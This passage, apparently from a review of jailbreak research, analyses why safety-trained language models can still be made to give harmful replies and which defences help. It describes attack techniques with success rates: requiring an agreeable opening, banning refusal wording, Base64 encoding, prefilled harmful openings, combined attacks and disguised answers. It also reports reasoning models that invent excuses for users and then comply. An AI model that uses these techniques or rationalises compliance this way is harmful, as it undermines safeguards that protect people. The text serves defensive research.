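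Measurements on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct agree with this. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, the local exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.89 with one judge and from 0.13 to 0.65 with another. At an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many attempts would halve the unbroken share, while at 0.89 they would divide it by almost eight.

Biroli also fitted the trap model and the beta distribution to data from up to 100 noisy versions of each prompt, then used them to predict the share of prompts left unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. On two Qwen models, the trap model's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. With one reply per attempt, the trap model's curve depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the bell curve, so it has no more freedom to fit the data than the beta distribution's curve.

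The same problem may also appear in Feng and colleagues' own results. The predicted success rate was too low in nine of their 12 combinations, which is the error a rising exponent would cause. The errors were mostly small because Feng and colleagues extrapolated only tenfold. Biroli found the two laws equally accurate up to about 300 attempts on the smaller Qwen model. The difference between the laws matters mainly for attackers who can make thousands of attempts.

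Biroli also explains exponential growth differently, as a result of benchmarks containing a limited number of prompts. Once an attack has broken all but the hardest prompt, the curve depends only on that prompt, whose chance of remaining unbroken shrinks exponentially. In random subsets of the 400 prompts, exponential growth started later when the subset was larger. If Biroli is right, μ in Halder and colleagues' formula would depend on how many prompts the researchers happened to test.

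This doesn't settle the question for adversarial strings, because Biroli tested only random noise and says that the trap model doesn't cover attacks that improve a string step by step. A string could still make the hardest prompts much easier to break, as Halder and colleagues observed. Repeating their experiment with many more requests could show whether their minimum harmful mass is real. If μ kept shrinking towards zero, the benchmark's size would explain the apparent minimum.

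### Most of one judge's flags were false

All of these curves depend on automated judges. Biroli used two judge models, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, to score four million replies from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, 10,000 for each of 400 prompts. Biroli then labelled 500 of them by hand without seeing the judges' scores. A reply counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even in partial or degraded form. The percentages exclude 37 unclear cases.

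| Judge | Share of replies flagged | Flagged replies that were harmful | Prompts never broken in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 0 of 400 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 5 of 400 |
| Both agree | 0.1% | 88% | 39 of 400 |

With Granite as the only judge, repeated sampling eventually succeeded on every prompt. When the same replies counted as successes only if both judges agreed, nearly a tenth of the prompts had no successes in 10,000 attempts.

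False alarms add up over repeated attempts, so they distort the curve most when the number of attempts is large. On the 20 hardest prompts, only 2 of the 97 labelled replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, and Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to these prompts. At that rate, Granite would mark about three quarters of the prompts as broken within 100 attempts even if the model always refused. The Granite curve for this model turned exponential at around 100 attempts, so the turn is largely due to the judge's false alarms. With the HarmBench classifier as the judge, Biroli's fitted model predicts the turn at about 20,000 attempts.

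Even the better judge isn't accurate enough for 10,000 attempts per prompt. If 21% of its flags are wrong, it wrongly flags about 6 replies in 10,000. If those errors were spread evenly over the prompts, only about one prompt in 400 would remain unflagged after 10,000 harmless replies each. The judge left five unflagged. Its errors probably aren't spread evenly, but a success rate of almost 99% after so many attempts is weak evidence of harm unless people check the replies.

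The judges also miss harmful replies. Of 96 labelled replies that neither judge had flagged, 3 were harmful. This suggests that about 120,000 of the 3.8 million replies that both judges passed were harmful, compared with roughly 29,000 of those that at least one judge flagged. Even at 1%, the low end of Biroli's confidence interval, the judges together would have missed more harmful replies than they caught. A correct curve might therefore start higher, because of the missed replies, and still leave more of the hardest prompts unbroken.

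The trap model predicted the results better than the beta distribution under all three sets of labels, so its advantage doesn't depend on Granite. But it predicted the judges' verdicts, and Biroli says the fitted barriers are not the rates at which people would judge outputs harmful. Feng and colleagues' estimates have the same limitation, since they treat the attack prompt, the reply and the verdict as parts of a single random attempt. Their two judges differed by almost 10 percentage points on the success rate of one attack after 1,000 attempts.

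The audit covers one small model, replies of at most 96 tokens and prompts distorted by noise, so its percentages may not apply to other experiments. Kapoor and colleagues' figures for harmful mass may have larger or smaller errors of this kind, because their judge labelled much shorter texts.

### Which premise the results support

Despite these errors, there is good evidence that safety-trained models still assign some probability to harmful replies. The model produced thousands of replies that both judges flagged, and most of these were harmful when Biroli read them. This supports part of the third premise, that a search can reach harmful replies.

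These experiments don't support the first premise, that the learned reward has errors. None of them scored the harmful replies with a reward model, and even ideal training on a correct reward leaves some probability on harmful outputs, as an earlier section showed.

In Biroli's comparison of Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction training, a typical prompt's success rate per attempt fell from about 49% to 1.2%, with the same noise and Granite as the judge. Under the formula for ideal training, a correct reward would produce the same fall if every refusal outscored every harmful reply by only about 4.3β, or 0.9 points with β at 0.2. This is only an illustration, since instruction training involves more than preference training and many of Granite's flags were false. A reward error could also have kept the rate from falling further, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell the two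 explanations apart.

The results give surprisingly little support to the second premise, about the size of the output space. Kapoor and colleagues found Mistral's harmful mass by following at most two tokens at each step, which means that much of this mass comes from replies the model is quite likely to give. Developers could have found these replies by sampling a handful of replies to each request. Even when the harmful mass is only 0.002, about 1,500 draws give a 95% chance of finding a harmful reply.

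Developers can sample that many replies for a list of known requests, but not for every way of wording them. The Qwen models' probability of giving a harmful reply was 0.004 on plain requests and about 0.9 with the worst of only 18 templates. For these models, the number of possible prompts looks like a bigger obstacle to checking than the number of possible replies.

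## Other explanations of jailbreaks

Earlier examples showed that a prompt can draw a harmful reply even from a model trained on a correct reward. Several groups of researchers explain jailbreaks without appealing to reward errors. Some attribute jailbreaks to conflicts or gaps in training, while others look for weak points inside the trained network.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to start its reply with an agreeable phrase. Following that instruction looks harmless, and a refusal rarely follows such a phrase in ordinary text.

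They tested this on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety evaluations. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when the prompt required an agreeable opening, compared with 6% when it required a plain greeting. Rules that banned the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25% of the requests, and the same rules reversed succeeded on none. So the content of the instruction matters, not just the extra text, although the counts are small (7 requests against 2, and 8 against 0). The agreeable opening never worked on Claude v1.3, another model from 2023.

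Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, which rewards safety but also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The formula for ideal training contains the same trade-off.

Developers could distinguish this explanation from a reward error by training at several values of β and checking whether an attack succeeds more or less often as β falls, provided that training gets close to its optimum at the prompts in question. Suppose the reward correctly scores every refusal 5 points higher than every harmful reply, but a prompt makes the reference model 100,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse. The ideal trained model then complies about 82% of the time when β is 0.5, but only about 0.02% of the time when β is 0.25. If the reward instead scored the harmful reply higher, halving β would make compliance more likely.

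Some conflicts between aims produce a wrong reward. Labellers like replies that follow instructions, so a learned reward might give so much credit for opening with the words the prompt demands that a harmful reply outscores a refusal. If the designers would still want a refusal, the reward is misspecified because of the competing aims.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand prompts that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. Their clearest example uses Base64, a standard code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With both the request and the reply in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the code.

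*Jailbroken* also reports an attack that combined Base64 with an agreeable opening and a ban on refusal wording. On Claude, the three techniques succeeded on 12, 0 and 5 of the 32 requests when used separately, and on 21 when used together. For at least four requests, therefore, each technique failed alone but the combination succeeded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same idea, that combining attacks a model can resist individually may produce a prompt too unlike the model's safety training for that training to work.

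Mismatched generalisation is mostly distinct from reward misspecification. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as safeguards failing to cover certain unsafe queries. Wei and colleagues likewise think safety training probably contained nothing like Base64 requests, so the model never learned to refuse them. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't have helped, because it would never have scored replies to those prompts.

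The two explanations overlap only if the reward model also fails to generalise and scores a harmful reply to an encoded prompt above a refusal. Measuring the reward gap can't distinguish this case from a lack of training prompts, but the retraining test described earlier for translated prompts could.

A reward model that can't read Base64 would be unreliable on requests written in Base64. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about filters and argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

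### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply h is

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) · π(rest of h|x, h₁)

where h₁ is its first token. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only π(h₁|x). The harmful reply then becomes rare, but a model that somehow produces h₁ will carry on as before.

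Most refusals have stock openings. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with one of two phrases for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also supplied the first words of a refusal to the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. Its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Changing only the opening can therefore make an unaligned model look fairly safe.

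To see whether safety training had made only this change, they measured the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones in both Llama and Gemma models. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat completed it harmfully for 42.1% of requests.

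Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of replies covered in training. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on what the model writes, and a model that has learned to refuse almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for failing to stop after one. This is the exploration problem described earlier, and it can occur even when the reward has no errors.

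Ideal training would often go deeper. Once a reply has begun harmfully, the formula still applies to its possible continuations:

odds of carrying on = reference odds of carrying on · e^(−gap/β)

Here the gap is how much more reward a reply gets for turning back to a refusal than for carrying on. With a gap of 2 and β at 0.2, the ideal trained model turns back about 96% of the time if the reference model does so once in 1,000 times, but only 0.2% of the time if the reference model does so once in ten million times. Shallow alignment could therefore result from incomplete training, from a reference model that hardly ever turns back, or from a reward that gives a late refusal no credit. Scoring some late refusals with the developers' reward model would test the last possibility.

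### Training models to turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, they put 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful reply before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other abilities.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
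| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's general quality changed little. Its win rate against an older model on everyday instructions went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

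The training examples contained no attack prompts, yet the model became more resistant to optimised attack strings. Reward misspecification gives no reason to expect this, because learning to refuse partway through a response doesn't correct a misranking of responses to the attacked prompt. Shallow alignment would explain it, since the usual way to optimise these strings is to search for one that makes the model begin its response agreeably. But the strings still worked on about half as many HEx-PHI requests as before, so either the model only partly learned to return to a refusal, or these attacks also exploit something else.

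Experiments with further fine-tuning support the same explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised Llama 2 7B Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the fine-tuning strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens and weakly penalized changes to later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

A model's first tokens can also be a good place for a safety decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) replaces the stock refusal with an explicit assessment of the request, followed by a decision that controls the rest of the reply. Training then affects the model's output throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. The trained and untrained models gradually converge after that.

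### Directions that turn refusal into answering

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, so a prompt is a point in a space with many dimensions, and an attack moves that point. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask whether a small move can make the model more likely to answer without changing its estimate of how harmful the request is.

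Let g be the direction that increases the inclination to answer fastest, and U the set of directions that change the perceived harm. The refusal-escape direction is

R = g − (the part of g that lies in U)

If refusal depended only on perceived harm, R would be zero. Suppose a unit step along the one direction in U changes the inclination to answer by 3, and a unit step at right angles to that direction changes that inclination by 4. R then has length 4, and an attacker can move along R without changing the perceived harm.

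Chen and colleagues prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network, and that removing R can conflict with usefulness. They treat the model's computations as analytic functions. If two analytic functions agree on any small open region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. The layers that would have to cancel R on harmful prompts also produce good answers on harmless ones. If these two tasks require different functions, no parameter setting can do both exactly.

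The word "exactly" greatly limits this result. An analytic function can come as close as we like to two different targets on two separate regions, so the theorem doesn't rule out developers making R very small. Chen and colleagues say a very small R might be enough in practice. They also don't prove that real models meet the theorem's condition.

Their experiments covered five models and five attack methods, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. They moved in small steps along a straight line from each refused prompt to its jailbreak version. Many attacks succeeded within the first 5% of the line, and R accounted for nearly all of the change in the model's inclination to answer.

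The set-up guarantees part of that last result. Chen and colleagues took U to be the single direction g at the original prompt, which makes R zero there. If an attack only adds tokens, the original tokens don't move, and U has no component at the added positions. The move is therefore at right angles to U, and the method attributes the whole change to R, whatever its cause. Only attacks that alter the original request could have given a different result.

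A better test would be to suppress refusal-escape directions and see whether jailbreaks become rarer, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. If these directions are the weakness that different attacks share, suppressing them should make many kinds of attack fail without any change to the reward. But a reward error could be one reason these directions exist.

### Shared machinery for harmful replies

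In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) study what lets a model write harmful text once an attack has got past its refusal. To estimate each weight's contribution, they multiply the weight by the gradient of the loss −log π(y|x) on a harmful reply. A negative product means that setting the weight to zero would raise the loss, making the reply less likely. They then delete the weights with the strongest effect, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks.

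Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful replies under several kinds of jailbreak. The models kept most of their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused too often. The extra refusals don't explain the whole effect, because the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text even when refusal was also disabled.

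Weights found using only one type of harm also affected other types. For example, deleting the weights that supported writing malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. So the deletion disrupted the models' ability to produce harmful replies but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

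This counts against the argument from the size of the output space. There may be enormously many harmful replies, but if they depend on a few shared weights, developers needn't suppress them one at a time. The same reasoning might not apply to a reward model, which these experiments didn't test. Orgad and colleagues also show only that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful replies, not that they are sufficient, since a model with only those weights would produce nothing useful.

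Preference training seems to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at successive stages of training. Before preference training, deleting the weights mainly strengthened refusal. Afterwards, deleting them reduced harmful replies even when refusal was disabled. Training had therefore reorganised the model internally without removing its ability to cause harm. This helps explain why a jailbroken model can still produce so much harmful content, but not why its refusal failed.

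### Self-jailbreaking

Some models give harmful answers after training that had nothing to do with safety. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers had made these models by training safety-aligned ones on harmless material such as mathematics and code. On 313 plain harmful requests, success rates rose from under 5% for the original models to between 60% and 95%. (The judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the threshold was 2, so these rates may include mildly harmful answers.)

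In many cases, the model's reasoning included an excuse that the user hadn't offered. For example, its reasoning about a request for ways to steal credit card details might include the assumption that the user was a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. The models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly.

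Yong and Bach measured how such excuses affected one 7-billion-parameter model, s1.1-7B. They used directions in its internal activity that track compliance and perceived harm. After an excuse, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average and perceived harm fell by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse, neither score changed much. When they artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, the model went back to refusing in many cases.

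A wrong reward is a poor explanation for this. s1.1-7B was trained on 1,000 worked solutions, without any reward. Other models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a reward for correct answers can be right on every training problem and still have no bearing on harmful requests.

Mismatched generalisation fits better. The models learned to reason towards an answer and do so even when a request is harmful, because their tendency to refuse did not carry over to the new format. Shallow alignment may also contribute, since these models begin with reasoning where the original models began with a refusal. Yong and Bach support this by citing Jiang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models became substantially safer when forced to skip the reasoning.

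Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning added to the original 1,000, and it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. If the failure had consisted of many unrelated errors scattered through a huge output space, 50 examples should not have been enough to fix it.

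### Unseen prompts or unseen replies

Training may cover the important replies well enough but fail because it leaves out most possible prompts, which are also too numerous to cover. Ten techniques for disguising a request can be used, alone or together, in 1,023 ways, not counting changes in wording.

Claude v1.3 provides some evidence for this. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in *Jailbroken* failed on it, but at least one other attack still worked on each of the 32 requests. The training had generalised across role-play prompts but not to other kinds of attack. Qi and colleagues' results are evidence against it. Their late refusals added unfamiliar replies to plainly worded requests, and this made attacks that change the prompt less successful.

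An experiment could vary coverage of prompts and coverage of replies independently. Researchers could build nine training sets from 1,000 harmful requests, with 1, 4 or 16 prompt formats per request and 1, 4 or 16 reply styles per prompt. The reply styles would include late refusals and harmful answers in unusual forms. The researchers would train a copy of the same reference model on each set, with the same β and the same number of updates, repeating examples from the smaller sets as needed.

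Each model would then be tested in two ways. The first test would look for unsafe replies that training missed, using familiar prompts and either drawing many samples or supplying a harmful opening for the reply. The second would use prompt formats absent from every model's training, with one sample per prompt. If unseen prompts are the main problem, jailbreaks should succeed less often on the new formats as the number of training formats grows, and extra reply styles should make little difference. If unseen replies are the main problem, the extra styles should help more, even on new formats.

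Running the whole experiment twice would also test the role of the reward. Trusted human judgements would rank the replies in one run, and a learned reward trained on the same coverage would rank them in the other. Attacks that succeed only with the learned reward would be evidence of reward errors.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run this full experiment. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) comes close in one respect. It compares using more prompts with using more replies per prompt, for the same amount of labelling, and finds that more replies generally help more. But it measures average reward, which may hardly change when a model becomes vulnerable to a few rare prompts.

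### Which explanations exclude one another

For a particular prompt and pair of replies, a jailbreak could be explained either by a learned reward that wrongly favours the harmful reply or by one that correctly favours the refusal but is outweighed by the reference model, but not by both. A third possible explanation is that training never used the prompt or anything like it. In that case, a misranking of the replies can't have caused the model's behaviour, even if the reward model would have misranked them. The explanation can differ from case to case, so an encoded request may succeed for a different reason than an agreeable opening does.

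Shallow alignment, refusal-escape directions and shared machinery all describe the trained network, so they can all be true of the same jailbreak. Training that rarely samples harmful openings may barely change how the model continues a harmful reply, or the weights that produce the continuation. A prompt that moves the model along an escape direction can then replace the refusal with a harmful opening, and the model completes the harmful reply. A poisoned reward could leave the same weaknesses in the network, so finding them doesn't show whether the reward was right.

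## Whether changing the reward or the output distribution reduces jailbreaks

Correcting the reward or the probabilities that training starts from, then attacking the model again, tests the explanation more directly than inspecting the trained network does. If wrong rewards cause jailbreaks, correcting them should make attacks fail more often. So should reducing the probability left on harmful outputs, if that causes jailbreaks.

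A successful remedy doesn't necessarily identify the cause, though. Qi and colleagues made Llama 2 7B Chat harder to attack by training it to switch to refusing partway through a harmful reply, which would help regardless of why the model had complied. A remedy is good evidence about a cause only if it changes that cause and little else.

### A safer reference for harmful prompts

Under ideal preference training, the odds of a harmful reply depend on the reference model's odds and on the reward gap. Su and colleagues, whose theorem treats jailbreaks as unavoidable, change the reference odds and leave the reward alone. For each harmful prompt x they write a safe version x_s, and the KL penalty then compares the model's replies to x with the reference model's replies to x_s:

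maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s))

The derivation in the first section still works and gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x_s) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Harmless prompts keep the ordinary penalty. In the experiments, the safe version of a harmful prompt was the same prompt preceded by a sentence asking for a reply that meets community guidelines and ethical standards.

In the earlier example of a jailbreak under a correct reward, the reward gap was 5 points, β was 0.5, and the odds of a harmful reply to the attacker's prompt were about 4.5 to 100. Suppose the reference model complies only 5% of the time when the safe sentence comes first. With the same reward, the modified penalty then lowers the odds to (0.05/0.95) · e⁻¹⁰, or about 2 to a million, so a harmful reply is much less likely but still possible.

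Su and colleagues used direct preference optimisation in their experiments and made the same substitution in its formula. Suppose the reference model gives a safe and a harmful reply equal probability after the bare prompt. Standard training then starts with an implicit reward gap of zero. If the added sentence makes the safe reply 19 times as likely as the harmful one under the reference model, modified training has to produce that same ratio in the trained model to reach a gap of zero.

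They took a public model already fine-tuned on example replies and trained it on a public preference dataset in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had identified the harmful prompts. They then tested it with ten attack methods and with plain requests, using greedy decoding. The averages in the table include the results for plain requests.

| Attack success rate | Before preference training | Standard training | Modified training |
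|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, average | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| AdvBench (first 100 requests), average | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| AdvBench (first 100 requests), plain requests | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Modified training did better than standard training against all ten HarmBench attacks and on plain requests. That consistency is more convincing than the size of any one difference. The modified method left the model slightly less helpful than the standard one did. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the model got 6.3 before preference training, 6.8 after the standard method and 6.6 after the modified one.

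Su and colleagues also tried putting the safe sentence before every prompt in the preference data, including harmless ones. This made the model less safe than adding the sentence only to harmful prompts. The benefit therefore seems to depend on treating harmful prompts differently, because if the sentence just made the model more cautious in general, using it more widely should not have reduced safety. The result doesn't explain why it did.

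### Why so many attacks still worked

After the modified training, the model still complied with nearly a quarter of plain HarmBench requests. Much of the remaining attack success therefore occurs because the model never properly learned to refuse, so the attacks had no refusal to overcome.

On AdvBench, by contrast, the model refused every plain request, but the most successful attack still worked on 53% of them. In the example above, the odds fell to 2 in a million because training applied the new penalty to the attacker's own prompt. In practice, the penalty applies only to training prompts that the labelling model classified as harmful. Its effect on other prompts depends on how well the network generalises.

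The comparisons may also have been flawed. Standard training raised the success rates of five of the ten attacks on HarmBench by 0.5 to 4 points. If some comparisons marked a helpful answer to a harmful request as the better one, training on them would produce the wrong reward, and changing the reference distribution wouldn't correct it.

Since the comparisons stayed the same, the improvement shows that attack success can fall without any correction to the reward, but it doesn't show that the reward was right. Cutting the reference model's odds of complying by a factor of 19 has the same effect on ideal training as adding β · log 19 to the reward gap, which is about 1.5 points when β is 0.5. That would offset a reward that wrongly favoured the harmful reply by 1 point, and it would equally strengthen a correct one. The greedy replies also don't show how much probability remained on harmful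 replies.

### Training reward models against their own errors

The natural test of the first premise is to repair the learned reward, retrain the language model on it and then attack the retrained model. Researchers have repaired the reward and retrained on it several times, usually to stop the model from learning to exploit the reward.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for errors in three leading reward models. They used the method mentioned earlier, training a language model to write replies that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Human judges agreed that these replies were worse than the alternatives in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model. One reward model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and a third to replies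 with no punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary reply beats one of these bad replies, then retraining it from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer found errors. Language models trained on the repaired reward kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

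Adversarial training hardly affected the reward model's safety judgements, however. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench was 85.1%, compared with 85.4% after conventional training. Bukharin and colleagues didn't measure jailbreaks, and these scores give little reason to expect fewer of them. Correcting a reward model's preference for unpunctuated text doesn't necessarily change how it scores a refusal against fluent harmful instructions.

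*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained reward models also led to better language models, as measured using a model as the judge. These language models stayed closer to the reference model, which is consistent with less exploitation of reward errors. Staying close helps against jailbreaks only if the reference model already refuses the attacker's prompt.

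### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models, and developers can subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two reward models signals a bad reply. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among replies written to fool one of the models, but only −0.05 among ordinary replies. A penalty on disagreement would therefore catch some of the worst errors but add noise to the scores of ordinary replies.

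Earlier experiments found that ensembles of reward models slow the exploitation of reward errors but don't prevent it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that such methods have had limited success because they don't directly address how reward models misgeneralise. If the training comparisons contain no examples of a certain style of harmful reply, every reward model in the ensemble may overrate it, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their own search also misses errors that all the reward models share.

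*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model against an opponent that picks the best of n replies according to the current reward. The reward model must still fit the labelled comparisons, but otherwise it lowers the relative scores of the opponent's picks. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), robust methods of this general kind penalise replies whose scores are less trustworthy, which reduces the incentive to exploit errors.

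In the earlier table, learned reward B gave a score of 3 to harmful replies in a rare format, and ideal training made them about a third of the model's replies. If pessimism had cut that score to 1, their share would have been about 2 in 100,000. Pessimism works here because the refusals are in a familiar style and keep their scores. But a jailbreak prompt can make every reply unfamiliar, including refusals. A pessimistic reward model might then lower the scores of both harmful replies and refusals, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

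*SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models on several "verifiable" safety rewards, which usually means scores from an explicit check instead of a model of human preferences. Three automated attacks using AdvBench requests succeeded 2.7% of the time on average against a model trained this way, compared with 6.3% to 13.3% for three other safety-trained systems. All four systems resisted every request made without an attack. On WildJailbreak, another set of attacks, the same training raised a small Qwen reasoning model's defence rate from 84% to 100%.

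This is encouraging for reward design, but the other systems came from different research groups with their own training data, so they differ in more than the reward. The gain on WildJailbreak is measured against an untreated model, and any extra safety training might have produced some of it.

### Safety scores that react to alarming words

Safe RLHF, a method published in 2024, scores helpfulness with a reward model and harm with a separate cost model. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming words than to what a reply means. For example, it gave a high harm score to a refusal that called the requested activity dangerous and unethical.

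Penalising refusals because they name the danger would be a serious reward error in a cost model, and Pandit and colleagues found many cases that look like this. They used XSTest, 450 prompts that mix harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. People judged 179 of Safe RLHF's replies to be correct refusals, but its cost model identified only 14 of them.

These numbers don't show that keywords were the cause. In another test, with 1,000 random prompts, the old cost model marked only 94 of Safe RLHF's replies as safe, although people confirmed that at least 714 were. A cost model with a misplaced cutoff would also flag nearly every reply as unsafe, whatever words it contained. Scoring pairs of replies that differ only in the alarming words would be a better test of the keyword claim.

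Pandit and colleagues describe one way the cutoff can go wrong. The old cost model learns from comparisons as well as from safe and unsafe labels. Five replies to a prompt provide ten possible comparisons but only five labels. If all five replies are safe, the comparisons still push the less safe ones towards higher costs, and can push one past the cutoff into "unsafe". The scores would still be in the correct order, so the reward wouldn't be misspecified in Xie and colleagues' sense, but a training method that relies on the cutoff would get the wrong signal.

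Their replacement for the old cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 replies labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. It agreed with people far more often on XSTest, but it was more permissive. In the test with 1,000 prompts, it passed 72 unsafe replies from Safe RLHF, while the old cost model passed 8.

They then trained a language model with the new cost model and attacked it with 120 unseen jailbreak prompts. The new cost model classified 14 of its replies as unsafe, compared with 98 of the Safe RLHF model's. Because the new language model was trained to get low scores from this cost model, it would probably get them whether or not its replies were harmless, so the result isn't strong evidence that repairing a reward prevents jailbreaks. When people compared the two language models' replies to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, they found the new model's reply less harmful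 58% of the time and the Safe RLHF model's less harmful 39% of the time.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the optimiser. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight of its harm penalty during training, whereas their method fixes the weight and applies the penalty only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. Researchers could separate the effects of the cost model and the penalty by training four models, one for each combination, and having people judge their replies to the jailbreak prompts.

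The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the new penalty. If the weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the optimal model's average cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. In practice, the researchers use a moderate weight chosen by experiment. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, as scored by the cost model, so it doesn't rule out jailbreaks that use rare prompts.

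### Checking the reply that was written

An output classifier is a separate model that checks each reply as the language model writes it and stops the harmful ones. It has to judge only the replies the language model produces, so developers don't have to find every possible harmful reply in advance and make it improbable.

But a classifier is also a learned function, and an attacker can look for its errors. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), the classifier Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms on requests without an attack, but it was much less reliable under attack. If a prompt makes a model comply 10% of the time and the classifier misses 1% of those replies, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, and more do if the prompt also makes the model disguise its reply.

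*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Its developers generated training examples from written rules about which kinds of content to allow and forbid. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past this design by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model disguise its answer. They replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. They also built a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small model screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

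Paid testers attacked all three systems, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
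|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been as vulnerable as the older system, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about a fifth of the time. The systems also guarded different language models, and the two-stage test used different questions and payments. The attacks that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions are better evidence. Testers found four such attacks against the older system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange system, after 100 hours.

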